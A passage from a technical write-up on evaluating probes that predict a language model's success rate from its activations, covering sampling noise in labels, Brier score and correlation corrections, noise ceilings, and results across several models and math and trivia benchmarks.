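Part of this may be sampling noise. Suppose the model would give its most common answer 70% of the time to the full question and 80% to the easier one. With 16 samples of each, the easier question would still show lower agreement about 19% of the time. If both true rates were 70%, this would happen 42% of the time. Matta and colleagues argue that noise is not the cause, because taking more samples made another problem, sensitivity to rewording, look worse. They did not report the same check for the two-step questions.

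A coherent reasoner could also become less confident on the easier question. Suppose the model wrongly gives the author's birthplace as Lyon and can name Lyon's mayor. It would be confident about the full question. If the prompt then gives the correct birthplace, Limoges, whose mayor the model can't name, its confidence should fall. The 31% therefore combines incoherence, sampling noise and sensible reactions to new information, and the test does not separate them. A better estimate would use many more samples and compare only cases where the model already gave the correct first answer.

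Coherence cannot replace calibration. A model could assign 0.9 to one answer and 0.1 to the other on every question, so its probabilities always sum to 1, while the answer it rates at 0.9 is correct only half the time.

Devic and colleagues argue that most uncertainty methods are meant to help people decide when to trust a model, so researchers should test whether the methods improve those decisions. Of the 22 benchmarks used most in the papers they reviewed, 15 were multiple choice and none involved high-stakes decisions. Only two combined a real use, realistic questions and a task that people find difficult. Devic and colleagues recommend comparing people who get a model's advice along with the model's confidence, people who get the advice alone, and people who get no advice.

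Devic and colleagues cite a study in which people performed better with uncalibrated advice than with calibrated advice. This could happen if people give advice too little weight, so that an exaggerated probability brings them closer to the right decision. But the most helpful amount of exaggeration would depend on the person, and the exaggerated probability would mislead anyone who took it literally. A developer could keep a calibrated probability inside the system and test different ways of presenting it to users.

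The objection is also weaker when software uses the model's confidence. Devic and colleagues exclude fully autonomous agents from their argument and accept that calibration measures may already be useful for deciding which answers to withhold. The program in the earlier cost example sends every answer with confidence below 0.9 to an expert and does not discount advice, so a calibration test on the questions it handles is directly relevant to its costs.

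## Scoring a regression probe against sampled success rates

A regression probe predicts a model's success rate on a question from the activations that the question produces, before the model writes an answer. Nobody can observe a success rate directly, so the tester samples k answers, grades them and uses the fraction that are correct as the label. This fraction is an estimate, so even a probe that predicted every success rate exactly would not match its labels perfectly.

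Studies differ widely in how many answers they sample per question. Yang and colleagues used 100. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, used 50 for small Qwen models but only five for the larger GPT-OSS-20B, whose answers take more compute to generate. Fewer samples make the labels less precise, so two equally good probes would get different scores in these studies, and a tester has to know how much the labels' precision affects a score.

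### How far a sampled success rate can be off

Here μ is the success rate, p is the sampled success rate and s is the probe's prediction. If the k answers are independent, the number of correct ones follows a binomial distribution, and p has a mean of μ and a variance of μ(1 − μ)/k. About 95% of the time, p falls within 1.96√(μ(1 − μ)/k) of μ.

| Samples per question | 95% half-width at μ = 0.5 | 95% half-width at μ = 0.9 |
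|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 50 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

Reducing the half-width to 0.05 at μ = 0.5 would take about 384 samples. The formula is rough when k is small and μ is near 0 or 1. At μ = 0.9 with five samples, for example, the interval extends past 1, and the model gets all five answers right 59% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore use the formula only as a guide to how precision improves with k.

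Noise of this size often changes the order of questions. Suppose the success rates on two questions are 0.6 and 0.4. With five samples each, the easier question gets the higher label only 63% of the time. The labels tie 20% of the time and are in the wrong order 17% of the time. With 50 samples each, the order is wrong less than 2% of the time.

The binomial formula covers only the randomness of sampling, not grading errors.

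### What the noise adds to the Brier score

Against sampled labels, the expected squared error for one question is

E[(s − p)²] = (s − μ)² + μ(1 − μ)/k.

To derive this, write s − p as (s − μ) + (μ − p) and square it. The cross term averages to zero because p equals μ on average and the probe's prediction does not use the sampled answers. That leaves (s − μ)², which is the probe's true squared error, and (μ − p)², which averages to the variance of the label.

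With k = 1, this is the identity that Yang and colleagues proved for single answers. The noise term does not contain s, so the best prediction is μ for every k. A probe that sees only the question therefore has the same optimum whether each label is one graded answer or the average of 100. Response calibration and capability calibration have different optima only when the confidence can also depend on the answer.

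Grading only one answer per question still makes a test less reliable. Using 100 samples per question, Yang and colleagues measured a Brier score of 0.0186 for stated confidence and 0.0216 for a probe, for gpt-oss-20b on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500. They then simulated 100,000 tests with one graded answer per question, and the probe scored better in 12.3% of them. The target was effectively the same in both cases, but the noise was sometimes larger than the difference between the methods.

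The noise term can also reverse the ranking of two probes tested with different values of k. Suppose that μ(1 − μ) averages 0.208 over the questions. The noise term is then 0.042 with five samples and 0.004 with 50. A probe with a true squared error of 0.020 scores 0.062 against the five-sample labels. A worse probe, with a true squared error of 0.030, scores 0.034 against the 50-sample labels and so looks better.

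### Subtracting the noise

The tester cannot calculate μ(1 − μ)/k because μ is unknown, and simply replacing μ with p gives an estimate that is too low on average. The expected value of p(1 − p) is μ(1 − μ)(k − 1)/k, so dividing by k − 1 instead of k gives the right average:

corrected squared error = (s − p)² − p(1 − p)/(k − 1).

Suppose the model gets four of five answers right and the probe predicted 0.7. The squared error is 0.01 and the correction is 0.8 × 0.2/4 = 0.04, so the corrected error is −0.03. A true squared error can't be negative, but the average corrected error over many questions is an unbiased estimate of the true mean squared error. Questions where the sampled answers are all right or all wrong get no correction, and larger corrections on other questions make up for this.

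Yang and colleagues point out that the correction doesn't change how methods rank on the same labels, because it subtracts the same amount from each method's score. It matters when comparing results across datasets or models, where both k and the average of μ(1 − μ) can differ, and when judging how close a probe is to perfect. With 100 samples, the correction is at most 0.0025 for any question, so it hardly changes a Brier score of 0.10. With five samples, it can reach 0.06.

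The formula requires at least two samples per question because it divides by zero when k = 1. A single graded answer gives no information about how much the model's answers to that question vary in correctness.

### Label reliability and the highest possible correlation

Noise affects a correlation differently. It spreads the labels out without adding anything that a probe could predict. The variance of the labels across questions is

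Var(p) = Var(μ) + average of μ(1 − μ)/k.

*Label reliability* is the share of this variance that comes from real differences between questions, Var(μ)/Var(p). The covariance between predictions and labels is the same as between predictions and true success rates, because the noise averages out. A correlation divides this covariance by the two standard deviations, and the noise has increased one of them. Therefore

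correlation with the labels = correlation with the true success rates × √(label reliability).

Correlation here means Pearson correlation. Statisticians call its shrinkage caused by label noise *attenuation*. The *noise ceiling* is the highest score a perfect predictor could get against noisy labels. This ceiling is the square root of the label reliability for Pearson correlation, and the label reliability itself for R², the share of the labels' variance that the predictions explain.

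The Beta distribution makes these quantities easy to calculate. It describes values between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its mean is a/(a + b), and the values spread out less as a + b grows. If success rates follow this distribution with mean M, their variance is M(1 − M)/(a + b + 1), while the average of μ(1 − μ) is a + b times as large. Dividing that average by k and putting both terms into the definition gives

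label reliability = k/(k + a + b).

When the number of samples equals a + b, half the variance in the labels therefore comes from real differences in success rate and half from sampling noise. The table uses a = b = 2.5, which gives a broad, single-peaked distribution centred on 0.5.

| Samples per question | Label reliability and highest R² | Highest Pearson correlation | Brier score of a perfect probe |
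|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.208 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.004 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.002 |

When each label is a success rate estimated from five samples, a probe that predicts the true success rates perfectly explains only half the variance in the labels. A probe whose predictions have a correlation of 0.80 with the true success rates would have a correlation of 0.57 with five-sample labels and 0.76 with 50-sample labels.

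The ceiling also depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If a = b = 0.5, most questions have success rates near 0 or 1, and five samples give a reliability of 0.83 and a ceiling of 0.91. If a = b = 10, nearly all success rates lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and five samples give a reliability of 0.20 and a ceiling of 0.45. A probe can get a lower correlation on one dataset than on another just because the questions are more alike in difficulty.

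Several studies of repeated sampling have used this distribution. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) uses it to explain how a model's success across a benchmark grows with the number of attempts. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third parameter for the distribution's scale. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) chooses the a and b that make the observed numbers of correct answers to 57 mathematics problems most probable.

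*Reliability formula*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, applies the same ratio to hospital readmission rates. It calculates the noise from the overall rate instead of averaging μ(1 − μ), and so overstates the noise whenever the true rates differ. In the example with five samples, this method would give a reliability of 0.45 instead of 0.50.

### Binning by prediction instead of by label

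Noisy labels can also make a perfect probe look miscalibrated if the tester groups the questions in the wrong way. Take 1,000 questions whose success rates follow the Beta distribution with a = b = 2.5, and sample five answers to each. For questions with u correct answers out of k, the average success rate is

(a + u)/(a + b + k).

A perfect probe predicts the true success rate for each question, so this is also its average prediction for the group.

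| Correct answers | Questions | Label | Perfect probe's average prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 93 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 of 5 | 179 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| 2 of 5 | 228 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 3 of 5 | 228 | 0.6 | 0.55 |
| 4 of 5 | 179 | 0.8 | 0.65 |
| 5 of 5 | 93 | 1 | 0.75 |

The probe's average prediction of 0.75 for the 93 questions with five correct answers is accurate, although it looks underconfident. Many of these questions have success rates of 0.7 or 0.8, and the model happened to get all five answers right. If the tester sampled five new answers to each question, about 75% would be correct. The questions with no correct answers show the same effect in reverse.

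For each 0.2 increase in the label, the average prediction increases by only 0.1. This ratio, 0.5, is the label reliability, which falls as k gets smaller, so the false pattern gets stronger.

Binning by the prediction avoids the problem. Among questions for which the perfect probe predicts 0.75, the success rate and the average label are both 0.75, whether k is 1 or 100, so the points lie on the diagonal apart from chance variation. This is the usual reliability diagram, except that it plots the average sampled success rate in each bin instead of accuracy.

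Psychologists had the same problem when studying human judgment. Some studies grouped cases by objective probability and found that people were underconfident, while others grouped them by stated probability and found overconfidence. Erev et al. (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and showed that the same data could produce both results. They explained this with a model in which random error disturbs people's true judgments.

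Random error in a probe's predictions makes the probe overconfident at the extremes. The highest predictions tend to be ones the error pushed up, so the average label in the top bin is lower than the average prediction. This is a real fault because users see only the prediction, but refitting the predictions on other questions can correct it.

A tester can make the label-binning mistake without drawing a diagram. One way is to take the questions with five correct answers out of five, call them "questions the model always solves", and report the probe's average prediction on them. Another is to label a question right if at least three of its five answers were correct, and wrong otherwise. A question with a success rate of 0.6 would be labeled right 68% of the time, and one with a success rate of 0.8 would be labeled right 94% of the time. At these rates, a perfect probe would look underconfident,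 because the labels reflect the chance that most of the five answers are correct rather than the chance that a single answer is.

### Correcting the correlation

Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the label reliability reverses the attenuation. Charles Spearman, who also gave his name to the rank correlation, proposed this correction in 1904. For a probe, the calculation has four steps:

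1. Calculate p(1 − p)/(k − 1) for each question and average the results. This estimates the noise variance of the labels.
2. Subtract it from the variance of the labels across questions. The remainder estimates the variance of the true success rates.
3. Divide the remainder by the variance of the labels to get the label reliability.
4. Divide the observed correlation by the square root of the label reliability.

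If the labels have a variance of 0.083 and the noise variance is 0.042, the label reliability is about 0.5, and an observed correlation of 0.45 becomes 0.64 after correction. The corrected R² is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the label variance, with the noise variance subtracted from both.

*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) shows how much computation the correction can save. The paper studies methods that predict how a model's outputs would change if the model were trained on different data. Testing such a method means retraining a model on many random subsets of the data. Because training is random, researchers usually retrain several times on each subset and average the outputs. Each subset corresponds to a question in a probe test, and each retraining to one sampled answer.

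Vary and colleagues write the attenuation as

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R),

where R is the number of retrainings per subset and λ is the ratio of noise variance to real variance. In the Beta example, λ is a + b, or 5. They measured median ratios of 3.43 for an image classifier and 0.19 and 0.39 for two language models. Their algorithm estimates the noise from the differences between retrainings on the same subset and subtracts it, as in the steps above. With two retrainings per subset, they could reproduce the standard five-retraining score as accurately as plain averaging did with two to five times as many retrainings in total.

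They also prove how quickly the error shrinks as the total number of retrainings grows. Plain averaging requires splitting that total between more subsets, which reduce chance variation, and more retrainings per subset, which reduce the attenuation. In their analysis, halving the error this way takes about eight times as many retrainings. With the correction, two retrainings per subset are enough to remove the attenuation in a large test, and halving the error takes about four times as many retrainings.

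Vary and colleagues did not test probes, but their proof for Pearson correlation should apply to them too. The proof requires independent subsets and noise with a mean of zero, and independently sampled answers to independently chosen questions meet both conditions. The size of the savings may differ for probes because it depends on the noise ratio.

Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* repeats several warnings from a 1996 review. Correcting a correlation does not improve the measurements or their predictive power, and the corrected value is not directly comparable with an uncorrected one or suitable for significance tests. For a probe, the corrected correlation estimates how strongly the predictions would correlate with labels based on unlimited samples. It should appear next to the raw correlation and the number of samples.

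The correction also magnifies chance errors. At a reliability of 0.5, an uncertainty of 0.06 in the observed correlation becomes about 0.085. The reliability is also an estimate, and if it came out at 0.4 instead of 0.5, the corrected correlation in the example would be 0.71 instead of 0.64. A bootstrap for a confidence interval should therefore recalculate the reliability each time it resamples the questions. In a small test, the corrected correlation can exceed 1, in which case Schumacker advises reporting 1.

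### Estimating the ceiling from split halves

Another way to measure label reliability is to see how well the labels agree with themselves. With ten samples per question, the tester splits them at random into two groups of five, calculates a sampled success rate from each group, and correlates the two across questions. This correlation, h, estimates the reliability of a five-sample label. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it to the reliability of the full label:

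label reliability = 2h/(1 + h).

In the Beta example, h would be about 0.5, so the ten-sample labels would have a reliability of about 0.67. Averaging the result over many random splits makes it depend less on any one split.

*Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) compares this method with subtracting the noise variance. Neuroscientists use both to judge how well a model predicts brain activity, which varies even when a person sees the same picture again. The two methods gave nearly the same results on recordings from people who viewed images or a television episode. Maier and colleagues recommend subtracting the noise variance when measurements are repeated under constant conditions.

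The split-half reliability limits R², so the limit on the correlation is the square root of the reliability. A common mistake is to use the reliability itself as the limit on the correlation. For example, a probe with a true correlation of 0.80 gets 0.57 against five-sample labels, which have a reliability of 0.50. Dividing 0.57 by the correct limit of 0.71 recovers 0.80, but dividing it by 0.50 gives an impossible correlation of 1.14.

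Both methods can overestimate a low ceiling when there are few test cases. Chance sometimes makes the estimated real variance negative. The usual practice is to replace negative estimates with zero but keep the estimates that chance made too high, so the average is too high. When labels are very unreliable, a probe test needs many questions before its estimated ceiling is informative.

The samples also have to be independent and come from the same conditions. If the tester takes half of them at one temperature and half at another, real changes in the success rate look like noise, and the estimated ceiling is too low. Shared errors have the opposite effect. If a server fault cuts off all five answers to some questions, the labels for those questions agree, and the noise looks smaller than it is. A faulty answer key does the same. High label reliability shows that new samples would give similar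 labels, but the labels may still be wrong.

### When ties and skew break the formulas

The square-root formula applies to Pearson correlation, but many probe studies, including the one by Lugoloobi and colleagues, report Spearman correlation. Vary and colleagues convert a Pearson correlation r to a Spearman correlation with (6/π) arcsin(r/2), which assumes that the two quantities are jointly normal. They also correct for a small bias in Spearman correlation when there are few test cases, but this correction assumes that no values tie. Ties are unavoidable with labels from five samples, which can take only six values.

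This hardly matters in the Beta example, where the ceiling with five samples is about 0.70 for Spearman correlation and 0.71 for Pearson. But suppose the model's success rates differ slightly but are all just below 1 on 800 of 1,000 questions, and are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the other 200. With five samples, the Pearson ceiling is 0.95. The normal formula converts this to a Spearman ceiling of 0.94, but a perfect probe would get a Spearman correlation of about 0.64.

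As with right-or-wrong labels, this happens because the perfect probe ranks the 800 easy questions among themselves, but they all have the same label, five out of five. If the probe predicted exactly 1 for all 800, its Spearman correlation would rise to about 0.92, even though its predictions would be slightly less accurate. When a model has almost mastered a benchmark, differences in Spearman correlation between probes may therefore reflect how they round their highest predictions.

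More samples help only slowly when most questions have nearly the same success rate. Yang and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b's success rates at two temperatures on GSM8K, a set of school math problems that the model solves about 96% of the time. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of success rates was only 0.67, although their mean squared difference was 0.0011. With 100 samples per question, sampling noise could account for at most about 0.0008 of that difference. When most questions have 99 or 100 correct answers, one extra mistake can move a question by hundreds of ranks.

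Simulation gives a better ceiling than the formulas when labels are tied or skewed:

1. Fit a distribution, such as a Beta, to the numbers of correct answers.
2. Draw a true success rate for each of as many questions as the test contains.
3. For each question, simulate k answers with that success rate and calculate the label.
4. Calculate the Spearman correlation between the true success rates and the simulated labels.
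5. Repeat at least 1,000 times and report the average and the middle 95% of the results.

The same procedure works for any other score. Its result depends on the fitted distribution, so the tester should check that the simulated labels have about as many zeros and ones as the real labels. A Beta distribution may fit badly if a benchmark combines questions the model never solves with moderately hard ones, in which case it is safer to fit the two groups separately.

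A variant of the simulation uses the probe's own predictions as the true success rates in step 2. It gives the score to expect if those predictions were right, like the reference correlation for numerical errors in an earlier section. A probe that predicts almost the same success rate for every question would have a low expected score, even on a dataset where a better probe could score well.

### Answers clustered by question

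Sampling 50 answers to each of 200 questions produces 10,000 graded answers, but they carry much less information than 10,000 answers to different questions. In the Beta example, treating the answers as independent gives the model's overall accuracy a standard error of 0.005. The correct value is 0.015, because the result depends mainly on which 200 questions are in the test.

The simplest solution is to take one value per question, such as its label or corrected squared error, and calculate the standard error from the variation between those values. For correlations and calibration errors, the tester can resample whole questions. If some questions share a source text or template, the tester should resample them as a group.

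As when fitting a correction, all the answers to a question have to stay on the same side of the train-test split. Otherwise, a probe that reads only the question could score well by memorizing it. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) avoids this by training several probes, each with a different share of the questions held out, and scoring each answer with a probe that did not train on its question.

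### More questions or more samples

A fixed number of graded answers can cover many questions with a few samples each, or fewer questions with many samples each. Suppose a bin of a reliability diagram contains 25 questions with an average success rate of 0.7, about half at 0.5 and half at 0.9. With five samples per question, the average label in the bin has a standard error of 0.054. Taking 100 samples per question lowers this only to 0.041, because the questions still differ in success rate. Testing 100 questions with five samples each lowers it to 0.027 and uses 500 answers instead of 2,500.

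Correlations follow a similar pattern. Suppose a tester can sample 1,000 answers in total, the success rates follow a Beta distribution with a = b = 2.5, and the probe's true correlation with them is 0.6. These are rough standard errors for the corrected correlation, based on formulas for normally distributed data.

| Questions | Samples per question | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 0.08 |
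| 200 | 5 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.09 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.15 |

The number of samples per question makes little difference between two and ten. Five is a sensible default because two samples give a less stable estimate of the noise. Without the correction, the five-sample design would have a smaller standard error, 0.06, but its average result would be 0.42 instead of 0.60.

More samples are worthwhile when the test has a limited number of questions or when the individual success rates matter, for example when deciding which questions to retry. They also avoid the need for a correction, which makes results easier to compare. Yang and colleagues took 200 samples per question and repeatedly drew smaller sets from them. In most of their tests, the Brier scores and the ranking of the methods were stable with 100 samples, and often with fewer.

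Training labels need even fewer samples per question, because the probe averages over the noise in thousands of labels. When Yang and colleagues reduced the training samples from 100 to ten per question, the probes performed about as well. They kept the same questions, so they did not test how much a probe would gain from using the saved samples to label new ones.

### Squared error or binomial likelihood in training

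A probe can learn from sampled success rates by minimising the squared error, (s − p)², as Lugoloobi and colleagues did. Alternatively, it can maximise the probability of the observed number of correct answers. For u correct answers out of k, this means minimising

−[u ln s + (k − u) ln(1 − s)],

which is k times the usual cross-entropy loss with p as the label. Both losses are lowest on average when s equals μ, so noise in the labels does not bias either of them.

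Squared error and binomial loss differ in how much weight they give to errors near 0 and 1. Predicting 0.5 when the success rate is 0.6 and predicting 0.01 when it is 0.11 both give a squared error of 0.01, but the second mistake raises the expected binomial loss above its minimum by about eight times as much. Binomial loss's heavier weighting near 0 and 1 makes sense statistically, since labels there contain less noise, and it suits applications in which a 1% chance of success calls for a different decision from an 11% chance. But it makes the probe more sensitive to faulty answer keys, because a confident prediction that disagrees with the key receives a very large penalty.

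The binomial loss requires predictions between 0 and 1, which a logistic output guarantees. A linear probe trained with squared error can predict 1.08, which the tester must clip to 1 before using it as a confidence. The binomial loss also automatically gives more weight to questions with more samples. Yang and colleagues tried both losses and chose cross-entropy for all three of their models based on validation results.

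Neither loss describes how much success rates vary among questions with the same prediction. A probe might predict 0.6 for a group in which half the questions have a success rate of 0.3 and half have 0.9. The prediction is calibrated for single attempts, but using it to calculate the chance of at least one success in five attempts gives 1 − 0.4⁵ = 0.99, while the true average for the group is 0.92.

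*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) fits a Beta distribution around each prediction. The mean is the recalibrated prediction, and the spread represents the remaining differences in success rate between questions. The paper estimates both from the number of correct answers in ten samples per question under each setting. Estimating the spread requires repeated samples, because with only one graded answer per question, a group in which every question has a success rate of 0.6 would look the same as one in which half have 0.3 and half have 0.9.

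## What experiments with success-rate probes show

Probes can predict a model's success rate from a question alone, but their advantage over simpler methods depends on the model and the questions. In the broadest test, by Yang and colleagues, probes usually beat stated confidence for two models but never beat corrected stated confidence for a third.

### Three models and seven sets of questions

The three models were Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode switched off, and gpt-oss-20b. Yang and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each test question. The questions came from two trivia datasets (TriviaQA and SimpleQA), three mathematics datasets (GSM8K, MATH-500 and the AIME competition) and two general exams (MMLU and GPQA).

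The probe averages the activations at the last token of the question over all layers, then applies one linear layer. This takes less computation than generating a single token. Each model was also asked, before it answered, to reason about its chances of answering correctly and state a probability. This reasoning takes about as much computation as answering.

The probe has an advantage in this comparison because it learns from graded answers. The researchers therefore also corrected the stated probabilities with isotonic regression, fitted on the probe's training questions. The table gives Brier scores against the sampled success rates, with the corrected stated probabilities first and the probe second.

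| Questions | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.184 / 0.110 | 0.166 / 0.116 | 0.081 / 0.103 |
| SimpleQA | 0.014 / 0.013 | 0.027 / 0.031 | 0.022 / 0.026 |
| GSM8K | 0.040 / 0.036 | 0.041 / 0.038 | 0.025 / 0.029 |
| MATH-500 | 0.050 / 0.037 | 0.082 / 0.047 | 0.022 / 0.022 |
| AIME | 0.154 / 0.109 | 0.133 / 0.058 | 0.055 / 0.097 |
| MMLU | 0.120 / 0.100 | 0.109 / 0.099 | 0.075 / 0.088 |
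| GPQA | 0.121 / 0.107 | 0.135 / 0.157 | 0.090 / 0.146 |

The probe did better on all seven datasets for Olmo and on five for Qwen. For gpt-oss-20b, it tied on one dataset and did worse on the other six. One plausible reason is that gpt-oss-20b can start working on the problem while it reasons about its chances, but the probe uses only activations from before that work begins.

Agreement among 20 sampled answers, without any correction, beat the probe in 12 of the 21 combinations of model and dataset, but it takes 20 times as much compute as answering once. It did badly on SimpleQA, where models often repeat the same wrong answer. For Olmo on that dataset, agreement had a Brier score of 0.114, compared with 0.013 for the probe.

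The Spearman correlations mostly agree with the Brier scores. On TriviaQA, the probe's correlation with the success rate was between 0.63 and 0.64 for all three models. On GPQA, it was 0.40 for Olmo, 0.21 for gpt-oss-20b and −0.01 for Qwen, possibly because there were only 348 training questions. On SimpleQA, it was at most 0.16, but the models solved only 2% to 4% of those questions on average, which means many labels must be tied at or near zero. If 90% of the labels were exactly zero, a probe that ranked the questions perfectly but gave no two the same prediction would get a correlation of only about 0.52.

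MATH-500 is an exception. For gpt-oss-20b, the probe ranked the questions by difficulty better than the original stated confidence did, with a correlation of 0.54 against 0.36. But its probabilities were less accurate, with a Brier score of 0.022 against 0.019 and an ECE of 0.046 against 0.005.

### A harder baseline

The weakest baseline in the study draws each confidence at random between 0 and 1. Its Brier score was between 0.21 and 0.32, which almost any sensible method would beat. Always predicting the dataset's average success rate is a harder baseline to beat, and its Brier score equals the variance of the success rates.

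The paper doesn't report this variance, but its other results allow a rough estimate for two datasets. If M is the average success rate and μ is the success rate on each question, the variance is M(1 − M) minus the average of μ(1 − μ). For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, M is 0.957, so M(1 − M) is 0.041. The paper does report the error from treating one graded answer as the success rate, which estimates the average of μ(1 − μ) at 0.024. The variance, and therefore the constant's score, is about 0.017.

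| Model and questions | Constant (estimated) | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 0.055 | 0.037 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.087 | 0.047 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME | 0.153 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 0.114 | 0.058 |
| gpt-oss-20b, AIME | 0.107 | 0.097 |

The Olmo and Qwen probes explain between 28% and 49% of the variance in success rates. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the estimated R² is about −0.3, so the probe's squared error was larger than the constant prediction's. The estimate for the constant has a standard error of roughly 0.005, so the two may be equally accurate, but there is no sign that the probe was better. The stated confidence didn't beat the constant either, and its Brier score of 0.019 is easy to get when a model solves 96% of the questions.

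On SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B's average success rate was 3.1%. Always predicting 3.1% would therefore score at most 0.0300, where lower is better. The probe did slightly worse, scoring 0.0306.

### How stable the results are

The ranking of the methods was usually stable with 100 samples per question, but using a single graded answer per question could change which method ranked first. When comparing only the probe and the two uncorrected methods that ask the model about its own ability, this could happen in six of the 21 combinations.

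These checks vary only the test labels. When probes were trained on ten samples per question instead of 100, the probe's Brier score for gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA improved from 0.103 to 0.086, close to the corrected stated confidence at 0.081. Ten samples cannot give more accurate labels than 100, so the improvement probably comes from chance variation in training. Retraining a probe may therefore erase a difference of 0.02 between it and another method.

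### Predicting success over several attempts

*Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If a probe predicts a success rate s, its prediction for pass@k is 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. Yang and colleagues compared these predictions with the observed pass@k for each question. The table shows the probes' mean squared errors.

| Model and questions | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 16 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
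| Olmo-3-7B, MATH-500 | 0.037 | 0.034 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.027 | 0.013 |
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 0.022 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| Olmo-3-7B, AIME | 0.109 | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.158 |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 0.058 | 0.139 | 0.250 | 0.299 |
| gpt-oss-20b, AIME | 0.097 | 0.097 | 0.074 | 0.058 |

On MATH-500, the errors shrink as k grows because the models eventually solve nearly every question and the predictions also approach 1. At k = 64, the probe and the stated confidence had identical errors for gpt-oss-20b on both datasets. Both probably predicted success on almost every question, so a constant prediction of 1 would have done about as well.

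On AIME, small errors in the predicted success rate become large errors when the probe is used to predict the outcome of many attempts. Suppose Qwen3-8B can never solve a problem, but the probe gives it a success rate of 0.05. The squared error for one attempt is 0.0025. For 64 attempts, the probe predicts a 96% chance of at least one success, and the squared error is 0.93. The probe's average squared error at k = 64 is 0.299, which is worse than always predicting 0.5, where the error is at most 0.25. A probe meant for planning many attempts has to distinguish a success rate of 0 from one of 0.05, but doing so barely improves the Brier score for a single attempt.

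The researchers also used the predictions to divide a fixed number of attempts among the questions. On MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b solved more questions when they divided the attempts using either the probe or the stated confidence than when they divided them equally.

### Human difficulty and model success

Lugoloobi and colleagues asked whether a model's activations encode its own chance of success or only how difficult a question is for people. They used problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), whose difficulty scores come from the results of many students. They trained linear probes on 640 problems, using the activations from just before the model began its answer, and tested the probes on 2,975 other problems.

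For two Qwen2.5-Math models, the probes' predictions had Spearman correlations of 0.85 and 0.87 with human difficulty. Their correlation with the success rate was lower, at 0.64 for both models. The table shows results for GPT-OSS-20B at three settings for how long it reasons. The last column gives results for a predictor that uses only the words in the question.

| Reasoning | Accuracy by majority vote | Human difficulty, probe | Success rate, probe | Success rate, words only |
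|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Medium | 78% | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| High | 84% | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.25 |

The paper concludes that a model's success becomes harder to recover from its activations as it reasons more. However, the success-rate labels for GPT-OSS-20B came from only five answers per question, compared with 50 for the Qwen models. Accuracy also rose from 60% to 84%, which pushes more questions towards a success rate of 1, where five samples are too few to distinguish them. Both effects lower the highest correlation a probe could get.

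The size of the effect depends on how the true success rates are spread. The table gives the Spearman correlation that a perfect probe would get with five-sample labels under four assumptions about that spread. Vote accuracy is used as a stand-in for the average success rate, and the perfect probe gives every question a different prediction.

| Assumed success rates | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
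| Some questions just below 1, the rest spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| All questions very close to 0 or 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Most common near 1 and steadily rarer towards 0 (Beta, b = 1) | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| One peak, which moves from 0.67 to 0.90 (Beta, b = 2) | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.51 |

From low to high reasoning, these ceilings fall by 14% to 27%, while the probe's correlation fell by 31%. Dividing each observed correlation by its ceiling gives a rough correction. The corrected correlation falls from 0.65 to 0.52 under the first assumption, but only from 0.83 to 0.78 under the last. Noise and ties could therefore explain from about half to most of the decline.

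This calculation shows only how much noise could explain. The paper doesn't give the distribution of success rates or link to the labels for individual questions, so it is unclear which assumption is closest. The researchers could settle much of this by estimating the label reliability from the five answers they already have per question. Taking 50 samples would also help, because under the third assumption the Pearson ceiling would then fall only from 0.98 to 0.94, instead of from 0.82 to 0.67.

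A second reason for caution is that the words-only predictor's correlation fell by 40%, proportionally more than the probe's. This predictor doesn't use the model's activations, so a change in how the model represents its chances of success can't have caused the drop. The labels must have become noisier, or success must have become harder to predict from the question, and either change would also lower the probe's correlation.

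For the Qwen models, human difficulty was easier to predict than success. At least part of this gap seems to arise because a question's wording is more informative about human difficulty than about success. The words-only predictor showed a similar gap, with correlations of 0.72 for human difficulty and 0.47 for success. Noise does not explain the gap, since 50 samples give fairly precise labels.

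### Comparing AUROC with Spearman correlation

The same paper reports that predicting whether a majority vote will be right is easier than predicting the success rate. This conclusion is based on comparing AUROCs above 0.7 with Spearman correlations of around 0.5, which are on different scales. An AUROC of 0.78 at 86.6% accuracy corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.33, using the conversion formula from the section on ranking errors.

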